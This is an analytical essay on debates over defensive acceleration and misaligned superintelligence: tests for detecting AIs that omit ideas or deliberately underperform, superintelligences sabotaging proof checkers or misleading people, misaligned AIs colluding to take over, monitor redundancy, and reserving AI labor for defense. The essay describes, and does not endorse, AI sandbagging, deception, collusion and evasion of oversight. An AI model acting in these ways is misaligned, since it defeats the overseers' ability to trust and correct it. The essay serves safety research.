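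Davidson proposed a test in which OpenBrain's employees would ask an early AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have some evidence that it was holding back, and they could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that a company would take this much trouble and wasn't sure how much the test would help, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

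The test can reveal only omitted ideas that people could think of themselves. It would work best on early systems, which are the ones Davidson had in mind. Training models not to omit ideas could also backfire. In an 80,000 Hours interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, recorded in October 2025, Rob Wiblin recalled her earlier warning that models trained not to misbehave may learn to hide their misbehavior instead.

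A variation on DARPA's planted software flaws might be harder for an AI to game. Experts could secretly solve some defensive problems, then give them to the AI mixed with unsolved ones. An AI that was deliberately underperforming would have to guess which problems the experts had already solved. It could still do poor work on any problem that was obviously too hard for the experts.

Kokotajlo answered Davidson by drawing a comparison with OpenAI. He argued that many people would like to prevent a few executives and politicians from gaining unaccountable power through AI. If outside experts listed the ten best reforms for OpenAI to adopt, the company would quite possibly be doing none of them. Yet the public doesn't conclude that OpenAI is evil, because people can't tell bad faith from an honest difference of opinion. He expected OpenBrain's employees to have the same trouble with their AIs.

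Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the outcome would depend on who was applying the pressure. He thought a few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a large one. A company's power over its own AIs, in his view, was more like that of the government and civil society. Kokotajlo conceded that the outcome would be different if everyone at OpenBrain supported d/acc and distrusted the AIs. He had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted the AIs and a few junior employees were worried.

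So the test is useful only if somebody runs it before anyone has reason to be suspicious. A company could run it on every new model, just as accountants audit firms that nobody suspects of fraud.

### Poisoned tools

The argument about tools began when one commenter suggested that people might make a deal with a hostile AI. If three misaligned AIs planned to divide the universe, the commenter asked, why wouldn't one of them help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80% of it?

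Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. If they asked the superintelligence for tools to verify that it would keep its word, he thought it would sabotage them, even tools with mathematical proofs. It would exploit bugs in the software that checks the proofs, or "bugs in human minds" that make people misunderstand what a tool does.

One answer to his first point is that people already have several independent proof checkers that no superintelligence has touched. A cautious user could run them all on old computers.

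But multiplying error rates, as one might for accidental mistakes, understates the risk from a hostile author. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, independently of the others. Only one faulty proof in a billion would get past all three by chance, but a hostile author searches for a proof that all three accept, and needs only one error that the checkers share. If they share no such error, however, extra intelligence won't help. Ruthenis says that the tools are "guaranteed not to actually work", which assumes that there is always a flaw to find.

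His point about human minds is harder to answer. Experts publish faulty specifications even when nobody is trying to deceive them, and a superintelligence could deliberately choose a statement they would misread.

The best precaution is for people to write the statement themselves, keep it short, and let the AI supply only the program and the proof. The AI then cannot word the statement misleadingly. It could still exploit mistakes in the statement, as in the case of the program that refused every withdrawal, or anything people forgot to mention, such as how long an operation takes.

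The strength of the objection depends on what the tool is for. For years before any AI could benefit from misleading them, experts studied the statement that no program can change another's data without permission. Nobody knows how to state precisely that an AI will keep a promise, let alone prove it, and a deal would need a tool that does both. Ruthenis is probably right about tools for judging a superintelligence's intentions, but he hasn't shown that people must distrust a verified operating-system kernel.

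### When ten suppliers amount to one

Buterin hopes to avoid relying on any single AI. Demski doubts that having more AIs would help much. Even if there were thousands of leading companies instead of three to five, he says, they would all train AI with similar methods on similar data.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much protection can be lost when safeguards share weaknesses. They discuss techniques for making AI safe, but the arithmetic also applies to suppliers. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques and tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are common to several of them.

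Real suppliers would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a city buys ten AI monitors from ten companies, and each misses 10% of attacks. For 5% of attacks, a gap in the companies' common training data makes every monitor fail. Each monitor also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten miss an attack is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

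Nine extra suppliers have only halved the risk, and 90 more would make almost no difference.

The city would do better to add a safeguard with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the rest. Suppose human inspectors miss 40% of attacks, including 40% of those that every AI monitor misses. They are much worse than any of the monitors, but adding them reduces the combined risk from 5% to 2%. This is a reason to maintain human skill even if the AI never breaks down.

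Finnveden warned that if several superintelligences are all misaligned, they may share the goal of overthrowing humanity and cooperate to do it, dividing the gains, even if their makers developed them separately. Davidson asked why they would all side with one another, since a single AI that changed sides could inform on the rest. People can offer such an AI payment through legal institutions that they intend to uphold, whereas AIs planning a takeover have to lie and break the law, which gives them less reason to believe each other's promises. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win.

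Finnveden favored offering AIs deals, but he thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer them a large share of future resources, even assuming that such an offer would prevent a takeover. He also expected that sufficiently advanced AIs could accuse one another in arguments that people couldn't judge. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects such deals altogether. It argues that an AI indifferent to people probably won't value keeping a promise for its own sake.

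Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about rivalry. He uses a simple economic model to argue that even an AI that only wants to acquire things would usually not take everything. If people can flee to a rival, each AI has a reason to treat them tolerably. An AI with no rivals would still want people to be productive, because it would profit from what they produced. Both arguments assume that people have something to offer. If machines can do all the work more cheaply, an AI loses little when people leave. For much the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to neglect citizens they no longer need.

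### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI owned by a rival company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he doubts that such an AI would be close enough to the leader. He fears that even six months behind would be too far during a very rapid takeoff. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had aligned its AI. But alignment takes time and effort, and he expects it to set a careful company back by more than three months.

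Davidson replied that a takeover would require a lot of physical infrastructure, which takes years to build, so a delay of six months seemed tolerable. He would be right if the defenses were still ready before the attack. For example, if a hostile AI needed 24 months to build its drone factories and a friendly AI started six months later, defenses that took 15 months to install would be ready in month 21, three months before the attack. If they took 20 months, they would be two months late.

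The same lead could be decisive in software, where an attacker with a scanner six months better than anyone else's might use it in an afternoon. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for filters and factories than for computer networks or propaganda, where defenders would have to finish their work before the attacker's advantage appeared. Kokotajlo also mentions a danger that timetables don't account for, which is that the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one hasn't prepared for.

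If Davidson is right, even one company that solves alignment would be valuable if the others fail. He takes this as a reason not to merge every company into a single national project, because if that project failed, nobody would be left to build the countermeasures.

### Defenses that nobody gets around to building

Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he commented. He challenged the more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses.

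These are two well-chosen examples rather than a survey, and there are examples on the other side. Researchers finished the proof of the seL4 kernel years before DARPA's hackers attacked the helicopter. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, but the backlog of unpatched flaws that followed supports Yudkowsky, because people had invented the defense early without arranging for enough workers to apply it.

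More time wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. A city that has had years to install air filters and hasn't may not install them in the next ten years either, unless somebody pays for or requires them.

### Reserving AI labor for defense

One way to build defenses is to use AI labor. As AI takes over more research, its developers will have to decide how much of this labor to use for making better AI. Supporters of d/acc have suggested that developers reserve a large part of it for defense.

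Cotra made a version of this proposal in her interview with 80,000 Hours, when she was a senior adviser at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. She says that by default, nearly all the AI labor would go into improving AI further, and uncontrollable superintelligence would arrive perhaps only 12 months after AI research is automated. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero, but she points out that there are many possibilities in between. The AIs could patch software, develop ways to detect new pathogens, help manufacture protective equipment and work on keeping later AIs under control. She would also like the transition to take ten years or more instead of one.

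OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that AI will play a growing part in their safety work, but Cotra notes that they don't say how much of their AI labor they will devote to it. She thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that they devoted too little. A company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

A promised percentage also needs careful wording. OpenAI once pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. If a company's computing power later grows tenfold, a pledge like that amounts to 2% of the new total.

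Wiblin suggested that AI might be easier to trust with defense than with alignment, where people would be asking it to correct itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon has a reason to do poor work on biological defense too. Demski makes the same objection, but Cotra is less pessimistic. She is fairly confident that people can get useful work from early AIs that aren't vastly more intelligent than they are, even without fully trusting them, but people must either check the work, which slows it down, or skip the checks and risk handing over control.

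A hundred thousand AI researchers could easily produce more defensive projects than anyone could evaluate. The maintainers of curl had the same problem with a far smaller number of bug reports. In February 2026, Buterin objected to putting more distance between people and AI, and ForkLog quoted him as complaining that the result today is "slop instead of solving useful problems for people".

A law could require developers to reserve labor for defense, but regulators would have to decide what counts. Defense is no easier to define than safety, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. A company could therefore count much of its ordinary work toward the quota. Cotra imagines auditors asking one team leader after another what they are working on, and she says that today's regulators lack the technical knowledge for this. If companies instead agreed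 privately to devote half their computing power to safety, they might break antitrust law.

AI labor is also of limited use for anything that takes a long time to make. Cotra gives stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment as an example. AI might design an excellent device but be no help in manufacturing ten billion of them, so she wants people to start on such projects now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI systems.

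Governments and charities could hire AI labor for defense, although this would leave them dependent on the companies that supply it. Cotra expects that when AI begins to automate AI research, the leading companies will probably be within a month of one another and still eager for customers. Later, a company that pulled ahead might keep its best models to itself or charge far more for them. She suggests that charities protect themselves by owning computer chips, or shares that would rise with the price of chips. This would help them cope with higher prices, but a charity that owned chips would still need permission to run the best model on them.

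### What the participants would have to settle

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that d/acc has a better chance the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. In his essay, Buterin wrote that he expected superintelligence later than 2027. He noted that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months, which would bring it to the length of a human career by the mid-2030s. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) has since put the doubling time at a little over four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the same number of doublings would take about six years instead of ten and end around 2031. Completing long tasks is not the same as superintelligence, but defenders who were counting on a decade may have much less time.

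Kokotajlo said in 2025 that he and his co-authors didn't think events would move quite as fast as in their story, and he regretted not calling it *AI 2028*. In July 2026 he still thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

Their disagreement about personal AI guards is mostly about alignment. Kokotajlo objected that no company in his scenario knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a rival's guard would be no safer than OpenBrain's. His co-author Eli Lifland added that people's ability to tell whether an AI is aligned might matter more than their ability to make an aligned one of human-level ability. The hostile AIs would have to keep people from learning how to tell, possibly for a long time, and Lifland thought that could be difficult for AIs only somewhat more capable than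 people.

The number of leading AIs is central to Demski's objection and to the argument over collusion, but how much it matters depends on alignment. If all the leading AIs are hostile, having more of them helps only if they work against each other. If one is friendly, it must be close enough to the leader to build defenses in time, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how close that is. Defenses that people design, test and install before such AIs exist are least affected by these problems, but they may not be enough. In Kokotajlo's example of a war, armor of that kind wouldn't have won it for France.

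Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including a page on the d/acc work that people could start immediately and an explanation of how that work would stop the AIs after they had won the trust of politicians and executives. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who would build the defenses. In his view, nobody could build good enough ones until 2028, and by then the hostile AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried.

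Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published his own proposal a year later. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, and estimates that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The summary of his interview describes a verified agreement between the two countries and a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible. Much of this is close to what Buterin wants. It would also give people time to install defenses that would take too long to install before a takeover in 2030.

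Even this slower plan would make society depend heavily on AI. The economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. To keep the process reversible, some people would have to keep practicing jobs that nobody needs to pay them to do anymore.
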